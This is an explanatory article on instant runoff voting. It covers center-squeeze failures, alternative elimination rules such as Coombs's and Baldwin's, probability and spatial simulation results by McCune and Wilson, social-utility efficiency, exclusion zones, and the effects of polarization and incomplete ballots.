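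Moving to a better position may not save the middle candidate from elimination. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) derives the conditions for voters spread evenly between 0 and 1, with candidates at positions *l*, *m* and *r* from left to right. The middle candidate's share of first-place votes is (*r* − *l*)/2, half the distance between the rivals, so it does not depend on *m*. The middle candidate trails the left one if *r* < 2*l* + *m*, and the right one if *r* < 1 − (*m* − *l*)/2.

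For example, if the rivals stand at 0.30 and 0.75, the middle candidate gets 22.5 percent of first-place votes. The left candidate always gets at least the 30 percent of voters further left, and the right candidate at least the 25 percent further right. The middle candidate therefore comes last anywhere between them, including at 0.5, where the median voter is. If the middle candidate stands at 0.5, the candidate at 0.30 wins because 0.30 is closer to the median than 0.75 is.

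Single-peaked preferences also limit how weak an IRV winner can be. McCune and Wilson prove that with three candidates and complete ballots, the winner cannot be the Bucklin loser or the candidate with the most last-place rankings. No one ranks the middle candidate last, so one of the other two has the most last-place rankings only if a majority of voters rank that candidate last. IRV cannot elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last.

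The winner can still be the Borda loser. If the four groups in the 100-voter election change from 36, 38, 16 and 10 to 34, 40, 18 and 8, C is still last with 26 first-place votes, and L still beats R by 52 to 48. But L has the lowest Borda score, with 86 against 88 for R and 126 for C.

### Three elimination rules that elect C

A rule can eliminate candidates one at a time, as IRV does, and still elect C. The table shows the results of IRV and three other rules on the original 100 ballots.

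| Rule | First-round figures | First out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | First places: L 36, C 26, R 38 | C | L beats R, 52 to 48 |
| Bottom-two runoff | L and C have the fewest first places; C beats L, 64 to 36 | L | C beats R, 62 to 38 |
| Coombs's rule | Last places: L 48, C 0, R 52 | R | C beats L, 64 to 36 |
| Baldwin's rule | Borda scores: L 88, C 126, R 86 | R | C beats L, 64 to 36 |

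Bottom-two runoff is the closest to IRV. In each round, officials find the two candidates with the fewest votes and compare them head to head, using every ballot. The loser drops out, the loser's ballots transfer as usual, and the process repeats until one candidate remains. A candidate can drop out only by losing a head-to-head comparison, so a Condorcet winner always wins, however many candidates run and whether or not preferences are single-peaked.

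Coombs's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate whom the most voters rank last among those remaining. When two are left, the one whom more voters prefer wins. Grofman and Feld prove that the rule always elects the Condorcet winner if preferences are single-peaked along a line and voters rank the candidates sincerely. In each round, only the two candidates at the ends of the line can receive last places, so a Condorcet winner with rivals on both sides receives none and cannot be eliminated. A Condorcet winner at one end has a majority of first places, and all of those voters rank the candidate at the other end last, so that candidate is eliminated.

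Without single-peaked preferences, Coombs's rule can fail where IRV succeeds. Consider another 100 voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | C | A | B |
| 22 | C | B | A |
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 20 | B | A | C |
| 8 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |

C beats A by 52 to 48 and B by 53 to 47, and has the most first-place votes, with 45. But C also has the most last-place votes, with 40 to B's 31 and A's 29, so Coombs's rule eliminates C. IRV eliminates B, who has 27 first-place votes to A's 28, and then elects C.

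Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among the remaining candidates, and repeats until two are left. The one whom more voters prefer wins. *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election* (Baldwin, 1926) describes the rule as a small change to Nanson's method, which in each round removes every candidate whose score is not above the average. On the 100 ballots, the average score is 100, so Nanson's method would remove L and R at once.

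Neither version can eliminate a Condorcet winner, because that candidate's Borda score is always above average. With *N* voters and *k* candidates, the average score is *N*(*k* − 1)/2. A candidate's score is the sum of their votes in *k* − 1 head-to-head comparisons, and a Condorcet winner gets more than *N*/2 in each. Baldwin extends this to incomplete ballots by giving two candidates half a vote each when a voter expresses no preference between them.

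The University of Melbourne's Senate had adopted IRV by 1882, according to Nanson. In 1925 the university tried Baldwin's procedure in elections for its Council and another committee. Counters had to record by hand which candidate each ballot preferred in every pair, which meant 15 pairs for six candidates and 36 for nine. About twelve people took 13 hours to process 2,238 ballots, and a third of that time was spent opening envelopes and checking voters' names. Baldwin considered the method practical for up to ten candidates.

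## Probability models: how often the winner is the weakest candidate by another measure

Ties aside, IRV never elects the plurality loser or the Condorcet loser, but a winner can still be the weakest candidate in other ways, as A was in the nineteen-voter election. McCune and Wilson measured how often this happens in three-candidate elections. They calculated exact probabilities for random ballots and also simulated electorates with different degrees of polarization. Most of their rates fall between 0 and 5 percent, but in one highly polarized electorate where many voters ranked only one candidate, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest social utility more than a fifth of the time.

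### Four ways to be the weakest

McCune and Wilson chose four measures on which IRV can elect the weakest candidate. They consider the Borda loser perhaps the most intuitive choice after the Condorcet loser, because researchers often use Borda scores to judge how well a candidate represents the voters. They use the Bucklin loser as a proxy for the candidate with the fewest approvals. Counting last-place votes mirrors counting first-place votes. Social utility, a common idea in economics, takes account of distances, which rankings do not record. McCune and Wilson do not present any of the four as the correct definition of weakness.

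In a three-candidate race where every ballot is complete, if the IRV winner is also the Borda loser, a majority of voters must have preferred the candidate eliminated first to the winner. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of their votes in the two head-to-head contests, and the average score is one point per voter. The winner has more than half of the votes against the other finalist, so a below-average score means they have less than half against the eliminated candidate. Either the eliminated candidate was the Condorcet winner, which makes the election a center squeeze, or the three candidates form a cycle, as in the nineteen-voter election.

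A Bucklin loser, by contrast, can be the Condorcet winner, so an election can count as a failure on this measure even though the winner would have beaten each rival one on one. In the 100-voter election where Coombs's rule failed, IRV elected the Condorcet winner, C, who had 60 first and second places combined, against 71 for A and 69 for B.

A candidate with a majority of first places cannot be the Borda loser, because first places alone give that candidate more than one point per voter. The candidate also cannot be the Bucklin loser, because when someone has a first-place majority, the Bucklin loser is the candidate with the fewest first places. A candidate with a first-place majority can still have the most last places.

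### When the candidates fit on a line

McCune and Wilson prove that in a three-candidate election with single-peaked preferences and complete ballots, the IRV winner cannot be the Bucklin loser or have the most last-place votes. Every voter ranks the middle candidate first or second, so a winner of either kind would have to be at one end of the line and ranked last on more than half of the ballots, which IRV does not allow. The last-place result holds for any number of candidates, because only the two at the ends can be ranked last.

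The result can fail when some voters cast bullet votes, ranking only one candidate. Suppose 36 voters rank A, B, C, another 34 rank B, C, A, and 30 rank only C. All these ballots are consistent with candidates placed in the order A, B, C on a line. C is eliminated first, all 30 of C's ballots exhaust, and A beats B by 36 to 34. But only 36 voters rank A first or second, against 70 for B and 64 for C, so the winner is the Bucklin loser.

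That outcome depends on the bullet votes being concentrated among C's supporters. If 35 percent of every group had cast bullet votes, about 20 of C's 30 ballots would have gone to B, who would have won easily. In general, if every group cast bullet votes at the same rate, A could beat B in the final round and still trail C on first- and second-place votes only if C had started with more first-place votes than B. In that case, C would not have dropped out before B.

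### Ballots drawn at random

McCune and Wilson's exact results come from two standard models with no political structure. In the *impartial culture* model, each voter independently picks one of the six possible rankings with equal probability. The *impartial anonymous culture* model treats every possible profile as equally likely, where a profile is the number of voters with each ranking. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (2021) traces the first model to work by Guilbaud in 1952 and the second to papers from 1974 and 1976.

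The two models can sound alike, but they give different probabilities even with two voters. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so two voters who each choose a ranking at random agree one time in six, or about 17 percent of the time. If we ignore who cast which ballot, two voters can produce 21 different profiles, and in six of these both have the same ranking. If all 21 profiles are equally likely, the voters agree about 29 percent of the time.

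The two models differ much more with thousands of voters. When 4,001 voters choose at random, each candidate gets about 1,334 first-place votes, typically give or take 30, so a majority of 2,001 is practically impossible. When all profiles are equally likely, one candidate has a first-place majority in nine elections out of sixteen.

The table gives the probability, for a very large electorate with complete ballots, that the IRV winner is the weakest candidate.

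| Measure | All profiles equally likely | Each voter ranks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Borda loser | 1.78% | 2.8% |
| Bucklin loser | 4.99% | 7.2% |
| Most last places | 6.38% | 7.2% |

The exact fractions in the middle column are 4301/241920, 115/2304 and 49/768. The last two differ by 1/72, the probability that a candidate with a first-place majority also has the most last places. When voters rank at random, no candidate has a first-place majority, so the Bucklin loser is always the candidate with the most last places.

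Majority winners also explain why the middle column is lower. A majority winner cannot be the Borda loser or the Bucklin loser, and more than half of the equally likely profiles have a majority winner. In the remaining profiles, where IRV needs a second round, it elects the Borda loser 4.1 percent of the time and the Bucklin loser 11.4 percent. Both figures are higher than those for voters who rank at random.

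#### How to calculate the probabilities

*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012) explains how to calculate probabilities by comparing volumes when all profiles are equally likely. The shares of the electorate with each of the six rankings must add up to 1, so the possible profiles form a five-dimensional solid with a volume of 1/120. Each condition, such as "A beats B", cuts the solid with a flat boundary. The profiles in which A beats both B and C have a volume of 1/384, which is 5/16 of the whole. The same is true for B and for C, so 15/16 of profiles have a Condorcet winner.

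McCune and Wilson do the same with the conditions for a weak winner. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the shares of voters who rank A first with B or C second, respectively. Define *b*₁ and *b*₂ the same way for voters who rank B first with A or C second, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for those who rank C first with A or B second. Suppose A has the most first-place votes, B the second most and C the fewest. B wins and is the Borda loser if three further conditions hold.

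- B beats A after C drops out: *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *c*₂ > *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *c*₁.
- B has a lower Borda score than A: 2(*b*₁ + *b*₂) + *a*₁ + *c*₂ < 2(*a*₁ + *a*₂) + *b*₁ + *c*₁.
- B has a lower Borda score than C: 2(*b*₁ + *b*₂) + *a*₁ + *c*₂ < 2(*c*₁ + *c*₂) + *a*₂ + *b*₂.

A similar set of conditions covers the case where A wins. McCune and Wilson used software to find the volumes, then multiplied by six because there are six possible orders of the candidates by first-place votes.

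When voters rank three candidates at random, each of the six possible rankings gets close to one-sixth of the votes, and small departures from equality decide the result. In a large electorate these departures are equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability of an outcome is the proportion of directions that produce it. For example, the directions in which A leads, B is second and B then overtakes A form a triangle on the surface of a sphere. Its angles are 60, 35.3 and 114.1 degrees, which add up to 29.4 degrees more than the 180 of a flat triangle. Dividing that excess by 720 gives the triangle's share of the sphere, 4.08 percent. Across all six orders in which the candidates can finish on first-place votes, IRV produces a come-from-behind win in 24.5 percent of these elections.

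#### Are come-from-behind winners weaker?

From McCune and Wilson's intermediate results, we can compare winners who led in first-place votes with winners who started second. The figures below are for voters who rank candidates at random.

| Winner's position on first places | Share of elections | Winner is the Borda loser | Winner is the Bucklin loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.5% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
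| Second | 24.5% | 5.2% | 6.0% |

A come-from-behind winner is about two and a half times as likely to be the Borda loser, but somewhat less likely to be the Bucklin loser. A Borda score counts a first place twice as much as a second place, which puts a candidate who starts behind at a disadvantage. Bucklin voting counts first and second places equally, so a candidate who leads on first places can still be the Bucklin loser if most other voters rank them last.

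Random ballots are almost never single-peaked, that is, consistent with a single ordering of the candidates along a line. Three-candidate preferences are single-peaked only if there is at least one candidate whom no voter ranks last, and with 20 random rankings the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) gives a probability below 0.26 percent for five voters and five candidates. McCune and Wilson's result about single-peaked preferences therefore almost never applies in these models, and IRV elects the Bucklin loser more often than in most of their spatial models.

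They regard voters who rank at random as nearly a worst case, because random rankings produce such close elections. Real voters do not rank at random, so the percentages are a baseline for comparison, not a forecast.

### Distance and social utility

The center-squeeze example becomes a spatial model when its 100 voters and three candidates are placed on a line. L is at −1.3, C is at 0 and R is at 1, and the four groups of voters are at the positions shown.

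| Voters | Position | Distance to L | Distance to C | Distance to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | −1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 38 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total for all 100 voters** | | **130.8** | **79.2** | **99.2** |

These positions give the same rankings as before. For instance, the 16 voters at −0.2 are closest to C and slightly closer to L than to R. L therefore wins again, but has the lowest social utility because L's total distance from the voters is the largest. The Borda loser, however, is R, with 86 points to L's 88.

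If L stood at −0.9 instead, no voter's ranking would change, and L would still win. But L's total distance would fall to 98.0, less than R's 99.2, so R would have the lowest utility. The same ballots can therefore come from an electorate where IRV elects the lowest-utility candidate or from one where it does not.

Even a Condorcet winner can have the lowest total utility. Suppose 51 voters stand at 0 and 49 at 10, with candidates at −4, 5 and 6. The majority at 0 is closest to the candidate at −4, who beats each rival by 51 to 49. The voters' total distance from that candidate is 890, against 500 for the candidate at 5 and 502 for the one at 6. IRV, plurality voting and every Condorcet method would elect the candidate at −4, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one in a ranking.

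### One cluster or two

McCune and Wilson ran 100,000 simulated elections for each of their spatial models, with 4,001 voters and three candidates in each election. They drew the positions of both voters and candidates at random. Repeating the simulations with 1,001 and 3,001 voters made essentially no difference.

In the simplest model, everyone stands on a line in a single bell-shaped cluster around 0. The polarized models have two clusters, centered on −1 and 1. McCune and Wilson varied the standard deviation of each cluster, a measure of its spread, from 0.25 to 0.70. A smaller standard deviation leaves fewer voters in the middle and makes the electorate more polarized. In some models the clusters are equal in size, and in others 60 percent of the voters belong to the left one.

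McCune and Wilson built two-dimensional electorates by giving everyone a position on a second axis. If each axis had two clusters and the positions were drawn independently, the electorate would form four groups, one in each corner, although McCune and Wilson describe it as two polarized clusters.

They also ran every model with bullet votes, giving each voter a 35 percent chance of ranking only one candidate. This is about the median rate in American three-candidate ranked-choice elections, excluding those where one candidate got more than 70 percent of first-place votes.

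The table gives the percentage of simulated elections in which IRV elected the weakest candidate. Each cell shows the result with complete ballots and then the result with bullet votes. All the two-cluster models here have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Electorate | Lowest utility | Borda loser | Bucklin loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One axis** | | | |
| One cluster | 0.19 / 1.4 | 1.74 / 1.0 | 0 / 0.0 |
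| Two equal clusters | 0.69 / 9.8 | 8.86 / 2.3 | 0 / 0.0 |
| Two clusters, 60 to 40 | 3.68 / 3.7 | 1.68 / 1.7 | 0 / 0.0 |
| **Two axes** | | | |
| One cluster on both | 0.11 / 0.5 | 0.33 / 0.2 | 0.89 / 0.5 |
| One cluster on one, two equal clusters on the other | 0.42 / 2.8 | 1.34 / 0.6 | 3.18 / 2.5 |
| Two equal clusters on both | 2.70 / 21.2 | 12.08 / 0.3 | 2.15 / 3.7 |
| Two clusters on both, 60 to 40 | 3.59 / 3.9 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.25 / 0.2 |

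The Borda figures for elections with bullet votes are based on half a point for each unranked candidate. Giving each of them 1 point or none, as McCune and Wilson also do, changes the figures in the table by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The Bucklin loser never wins on one axis because preferences there are single-peaked and bullet voting is about equally common in all groups. On two axes, preferences need not be single-peaked, and the Bucklin loser can win.

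With complete ballots, the candidate with the most last-place votes wins 1.27 percent of elections when there is one cluster on both axes, and 8.53 percent when there are two equal clusters on both. In about three-quarters of the elections counted in the second figure, the winner has a first-place majority. In the rest, which make up 2.15 percent of all elections with two equal clusters on both axes, the winner is the Bucklin loser.

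#### Why polarization and bullet votes matter

With complete ballots and two equal clusters on both axes, IRV elects the Borda loser in 12.08 percent of elections and the candidate with the lowest utility in 2.70 percent. With bullet votes, it elects the Borda loser in 0.3 percent and the candidate with the lowest utility in 21.2 percent.

McCune and Wilson looked at the candidates' positions in many of the simulated elections and found that, with complete ballots, weak winners usually came from a center squeeze. In a typical case on one axis, two candidates shared one camp and the third had the other to themselves. In an example with 100 voters, B stands at −1.3 on the left, while C and A stand at 0.8 and 1.1 on the right.

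| Voters | Position | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | −1 | B | C | A |
| 25 | 0.8 | C | A | B |
| 26 | 1.1 | A | C | B |

C has the fewest first-place votes and drops out. All of C's votes go to A, who beats B by 51 to 49.

| Candidate | First places | Borda score | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 77 | 110.4 |
| B | 49 | 98 | 129.6 |
| C | 25 | 125 | 96.0 |

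A wins but has the lowest Borda score, because A and C split the right's first-place votes and the left ranked A last. B has the lowest utility but narrowly loses.

Now suppose nine of A's voters and nine of C's, about 35 percent of each group, rank only their first choice. C still drops out first, but only 16 of C's 25 votes transfer to A, and B wins 49 to 42. IRV now elects the candidate with the lowest utility, who is not the Borda loser. These bullet votes bring back the vote-splitting that transfers normally prevent, so the smaller camp, which has only one candidate, wins.

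When there were bullet votes, IRV generally elected the Borda loser only if the candidates were in a much less common arrangement, with two very close together near the center of one cluster and the third even further out on the opposite side. McCune and Wilson do not know why these exact conditions matter, but the rates are low because the conditions are so narrow.

Greater polarization usually, but not always, makes weak winners more common. When the left cluster has 60 percent of the voters, IRV elects the Borda loser less often as the clusters become tighter. McCune and Wilson found that when IRV did elect the Borda loser in this setting, the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner were usually both in the left cluster, with the IRV winner further left, and the third candidate was just right of the middle. The third candidate needs some voters near the center to avoid being the Borda loser,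 and very tight clusters leave almost none there.

### The same elections under plurality and Condorcet methods

McCune and Wilson compared IRV with plurality voting and with a Condorcet method, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. More than 99 percent of their simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, so the choice among Condorcet methods made almost no difference.

Each rule elects a different candidate in the previous example. Plurality voting elects B, who has the most first-place votes and the lowest utility. IRV elects A, the Borda loser. A Condorcet method elects C, who beats A by 74 to 26 and B by 51 to 49 and has the best score on both measures.

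In the two-dimensional polarized simulations, plurality voting was much more likely than IRV to elect the candidate with the lowest utility. The Condorcet method elected this candidate slightly less often than IRV, and the gap was substantial only in highly polarized electorates. With bullet votes, the rates for IRV and the Condorcet method both rose and were about equal.

The example also suggests why the Condorcet method loses its advantage. When nine of A's 26 voters rank only A, their ballots no longer help C against B. B then beats C by 49 to 42 and beats A by the same margin. B, the candidate with the lowest utility, becomes the Condorcet winner, and all three rules elect B.

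The Condorcet method does much better on Borda scores, because a Condorcet winner always scores above average when ballots are complete. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) provides a way to extend this result to incomplete ballots if unranked candidates share the remaining points equally. Each ballot is counted twice, with the unranked candidates added in one order the first time and in the reverse order the second. This doubles every candidate's score and does not change who wins any head-to-head comparison. The ballots are now complete, so a Condorcet winner must again score above average.

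That guarantee depends on how the unranked candidates score. Suppose 51 voters rank only A, 25 rank B > C > A, and 24 rank C > B > A. A has a first-place majority, so IRV, plurality voting and any Condorcet method would elect A. If each unranked candidate gets a full point, A is the Borda loser, with 102 points to B's 125 and C's 124. If each gets half a point, A has the highest score, with 102 points to B's 99.5 and C's 98.5. In McCune and Wilson's simulations, the Condorcet method nevertheless outperformed the other two rules even when unranked candidates got a full point.

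Plurality voting does fairly well against IRV on Borda scores when voters form two equal, polarized clusters. It usually elects the only candidate in one of the clusters, whose many first-place votes keep their Borda score high. For example, B scores 98 points to A's 77, despite being furthest from the voters overall.

Unlike IRV, plurality voting can elect a Condorcet loser. It does so in one of every 36 three-candidate elections when all profiles are equally likely, according to Wilson and Pritchard. Like IRV, the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, as *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) points out.

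McCune and Wilson found that Condorcet methods often elected the plurality loser in their simulations. They accept that this may sometimes be desirable, but question whether voters would often tolerate it.

### Random bullet votes, sincere voters and a field of three

The 21.2 percent peak may depend heavily on the assumption that voters leave candidates off their ballots at random. Under that assumption, a voter on the right is as likely to leave off the other right-wing candidate as a voter on the left is to leave off a candidate they strongly oppose. Voters might instead rank only candidates whose views are close enough to their own. If everyone in the example ranked only candidates within a distance of 1, the left's 49 voters would rank only B, and the right's 51 would rank both A and C. All of C's votes would then go to A, who would beat B by 51 to 49, as with complete ballots. A would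 also become the Condorcet winner, beating C by 26 to 25, because B's voters would no longer rank either of those two above the other.

McCune and colleagues modeled both kinds of incomplete ballot in their study of candidate moderation and found that they affected the results differently. They knew of no thorough study of why voters rank so few candidates, so they could not tell which kind is more realistic. Voters may also rank few candidates for other reasons, such as a request from their favorite candidate. Even a distance limit can misrepresent a voter who dislikes one distant candidate enough to rank a less distant one above them.

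The number of candidates that voters rank can change who wins. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) shortened the ballots from 168 real elections to different maximum lengths. In about a quarter of the elections, the winner depended on the length.

McCune and Wilson's simulated voters also rank the candidates sincerely. With complete ballots, B's supporters in the example end up with A, their last choice. They could have elected C, their second choice, by ranking C first, but the simulations do not include such strategic voting. The simulated candidates also do not choose their positions or whether to run. A party that expected two candidates to split its camp might nominate only one. Such splits, which produce many of the weak winners, would then be less common in real elections than in random draws.

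All the calculations cover only three candidates. McCune and Wilson expect weak winners to remain rare with more candidates, because real elections seldom have more than three viable ones, but they have not tested this. They also measured social utility only by adding up distances, and suggest checking whether other definitions give similar results.

Models like these predict some other IRV oddities, such as elections where the winner could have lost by gaining support, much more often than they occur in real ballot data. When McCune and Wilson applied the same measures to real elections, they found no consistent gap of this kind for weak winners.

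## Simulated electorates: how far winners are from the typical voter

A voting method that rarely elects the worst candidate may still often elect a mediocre one. McCune and Wilson's rates show how often the candidate with the lowest social utility wins, but not how good the other winners were. Researchers measure that with social-utility efficiency, which compares the winners' average total benefit to voters with the most any candidate could have provided, and with the winner's average distance from the median voter, who has half of the electorate on each side. When voters rank every candidate, IRV usually does better than plurality voting and worse than Condorcet methods on both measures. The gap between IRV and Condorcet methods depends heavily on how the voters and candidates are simulated.

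### How to calculate social-utility efficiency

Efficiency is a scale on which a randomly picked candidate scores 0 and the candidate with the highest social utility scores 100 percent. The formula uses averages over many elections:

efficiency = (winners' utility − random candidates' utility) / (best candidates' utility − random candidates' utility)

Two elections show how it works. In the first, the 100-voter center squeeze, L is at −1.3, C at 0 and R at 1, and IRV elects L. In the second, six of L's voters move from −1 to −0.6, which is slightly closer to C than to L, so C wins.

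| Election | IRV winner | Winner's total distance | Average of the three candidates | Lowest total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | L | 130.8 | 103.1 | 79.2 |
| Six voters moved | C | 76.8 | 102.3 | 76.8 |

L is 27.7 units worse than a random pick, and C is 25.5 units better. Together the two winners are 2.3 units worse than random picks, while the best candidates would have been 49.3 units better. IRV's efficiency over the two elections is about −5 percent, because the loss from the center squeeze slightly exceeds the gain from electing the best candidate in the other election. If IRV elected C in nine elections out of ten, its efficiency would be about 80 percent.

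Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* points out that subtracting the random candidate's utility makes the differences between methods look larger. It also notes that many people doubt that anyone can add up the benefits to different voters, because utility has no standard unit.

### Merrill's benchmark and a later test

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, estimated this measure for seven voting methods and how often each elected the Condorcet winner. Accurate Democracy reproduces similar estimates from Merrill's later book, for elections with five candidates. In the spatial models, voters form a bell-shaped cluster on two or four issues, and candidates are either as spread out as the voters or half as spread out. The figures below are percentages, and the ranges cover four versions of each model.

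| Electorate | IRV | Plurality | Borda | Black's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 82 | 70 | 95 | 93 |
| Candidates as spread out as voters | 88 to 98 | 64 to 93 | 98 to 99 | 97 to 99 |
| Candidates half as spread out | 40 to 82 | −1 to 52 | 96 to 99 | 96 to 98 |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the candidate with the highest Borda score otherwise. Its results are nearly as good as Borda's, so Merrill inferred that a Condorcet winner generally has high social utility, though not always the highest.

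IRV does almost as well as these methods when candidates are as spread out as the voters, but much worse when candidates cluster near the center. In a tight group, the candidates at the edges are the closest choice for every voter further out, so those in the middle get few first-place votes. IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 78 to 97 percent of elections with widely spread candidates but in only 34 to 72 percent with tightly grouped ones.

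Accurate Democracy also reports a 1978 simulation by Chamberlin and Cohen with four tightly grouped candidates. IRV elected the candidate nearest the center of the electorate 33 percent of the time and the furthest 5 percent of the time. A Condorcet method elected the nearest 87 percent of the time. Plurality voting elected the nearest 23 percent of the time and the furthest 38 percent.

Holliday and Pacuit ran a much larger test of 36 voting methods in *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (2024). Their spatial model had 15 parameters, and the simulations took nearly a million hours of processor time. They scored each election separately and then averaged the scores, so that elections with large differences between candidates would not dominate the result. On the two 100-voter elections, IRV would score −116 percent and 100 percent, for an average of −8 percent instead of −5 percent.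 Condorcet and Borda methods had the highest expected utility in their simulations, and IRV and plurality voting did significantly worse.

### When a moderate shuts out extreme candidates

IRV's advantage over plurality voting has a mathematical basis, at least when candidates and voters fit on a line. Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* proves that if any candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner must also come from that interval. An interval with this property is called an *exclusion zone*.

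To see why, suppose X is the only candidate left in the zone. While X has rivals on both sides, the nearest ones are below 1/6 and above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart. X gets the votes from half of that gap, which is more than a third of the total, so X cannot be last among three or more candidates. Eventually, X has rivals on only one side. If they are on the right, the nearest is above 5/6 and X is at 1/6 or higher. The midpoint between them is past 1/2, so X has a majority. The same argument works if they are on the left.

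No smaller interval centered on 1/2 has this property. With candidates at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, the first-place shares are 32.5, 35 and 32.5 percent, so one of the outer candidates drops out and the middle candidate wins. If the outer candidates move to 0.2 and 0.8, the shares are 35, 30 and 35 percent, and the middle candidate drops out. The zone contains two-thirds of the voters, so the theorem rules out winners at the far ends but still allows candidates closer to the middle to cause a center squeeze.

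Under plurality voting, no interval strictly inside the line gives this protection, because enough extra candidates can split the moderates' votes and let someone outside the interval win. Under a Condorcet method, every symmetric interval around the median is an exclusion zone, because the candidate nearest the median always wins. IRV therefore gives a guarantee that plurality lacks, though a weaker one than a Condorcet method gives. IRV's guarantee also holds for some electorates with more voters toward the extremes, but it fails once polarization passes a certain threshold.

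If candidates' positions are random and evenly distributed, the chance that none of them is in the zone is (1/3)^k for k candidates. With four candidates this is about 1.2 percent, and it approaches zero as more candidates run.

#### More than one issue

The guarantee disappears if voters are evenly spread over a rectangle instead of a line, as they might be if they disagreed about two separate issues. In *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025) prove that IRV then has no exclusion zone except the whole rectangle. The same is true of boxes with three or more dimensions.

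Their proof uses a chain of elections. Any exclusion zone must include the center of the rectangle, because a candidate there beats or ties with every other candidate one on one. But the center candidate can lose an IRV election with several candidates, so the zone must also include the winner's position. If that winner can lose another election, the zone must include the next winner's position too. Tomlinson and colleagues continue the chain until the winner is at a position that loses to or ties with every other position one on one. A candidate there can win only with the help of a tie, but that is enough, because an exclusion zone has to hold however ties are broken. For the same reason, a candidate at any other position can win against this one, so the zone must include every position.

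Some irregular spaces with more than one dimension do have smaller exclusion zones. Tomlinson and colleagues also examined 56 school friendship networks, treating students as voters who prefer candidates closer to them in the network. They found probable zones in 33 and showed that the other 23 had none. The zones contained 95 percent of the students on average, so the excluded candidates were mostly at the fringes.

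### Polarized voters and a candidate at the median

In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson and Ganz (2023) studied how often IRV eliminates a candidate who stands exactly at the median. In their model, the median candidate faces two rivals, one drawn at random from the voters on the left and one from those on the right. The median candidate is the Condorcet winner, and so loses only by coming last in the first round. The rival closer to the median then wins.

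With evenly spread voters, this setup produces a center squeeze for two-thirds of the possible pairs of rivals. In those cases, both rivals are often well inside the exclusion zone, where the theorem doesn't rule out the median candidate losing.

Polarization can help or hurt the median candidate, because it changes both the voters and the people who run. If moderate voters move outward, more of them prefer one of the rivals. If only voters who are already far out move further, rivals drawn from that group also tend to be more extreme, leaving more first-place votes for the median candidate. If all voters move outward proportionally, the median candidate's expected share of first-place votes does not rise, and it falls if the shift also opens a gap in the middle. Atkinson and Ganz think a hollowed-out center is closer to recent American experience.

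In their model, IRV never elects someone further from the median than plurality voting does with the same three candidates. Under IRV, adding the median candidate to a two-way race between the other two either elects the median candidate or leaves the result unchanged.

### Electorates built from survey answers

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, simulated elections in every American state. Their voters came from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey with more than 50,000 respondents. They divided a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal sections and placed respondents in them by party identification, with strong Democrats at one end, strong Republicans at the other and people who leaned toward neither party in the middle. Most states had two large groups near the ends.

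For each election, they picked four voters at random to be the candidates and had everyone else rank all four by distance. Foley, in an Election Law Blog summary of a draft, reports 250,000 elections per state, while McCune and colleagues, describing the article, report 100,000. IRV winners were on average further from the median than Condorcet winners in every state, and the difference was largest in states with two opposed camps.

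*Shaky political “science” misses mark on ranked choice voting* objects that IRV elected the Condorcet winner in only 60 percent of these simulations, compared with 99 percent of real elections. This gap is a good reason not to treat the simulations as forecasts. But the two percentages describe different kinds of contest, because the four random voters who serve as candidates in the simulations can all be competitive, while real elections seldom have more than three competitive candidates.

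#### Adding incomplete ballots

McCune and colleagues rebuilt the simulations to test how much the result depended on ideal voters. They used the same survey but placed people by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, which produced three camps in most states. They also made a two-camp version by moving many self-described moderates toward the party they identified with. For each state, they simulated 100,001 voters and ran 100,000 elections under each combination of assumptions.

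They then changed the voters' behavior in several ways. In one model, voters ranked only candidates within a certain distance, and in another they left candidates off at random. Both produced bullet votes at about the real American rate. Other models had voters stay home if no candidate was close enough, or misjudge each candidate's position by up to 0.14.

The table shows the winner's average distance from the median across all states and the District of Columbia, for four candidates and two-camp electorates. The last column shows how much farther from the median the average IRV winner was than the average Condorcet winner.

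| Voters' behavior | IRV | Condorcet | Plurality | IRV–Condorcet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank everyone, know exact positions | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.197 | 41% |
| Misjudge positions | 0.141 | 0.101 | 0.212 | 40% |
| Stay home if no candidate is close | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.203 | 30% |
| Leave candidates off at random | 0.152 | 0.129 | 0.197 | 18% |
| Rank only nearby candidates | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.197 | 3% |
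| Rank only nearby candidates, stay home and misjudge | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.203 | 6% |

Incomplete ballots account for most of the change. Misjudging candidates' positions altered about 55 percent of ballots in four-candidate elections but hardly affected the average distances. When voters ranked only nearby candidates, the gap nearly closed because the Condorcet winners' average distance rose from 0.101 to 0.144, not because the IRV winners became more moderate.

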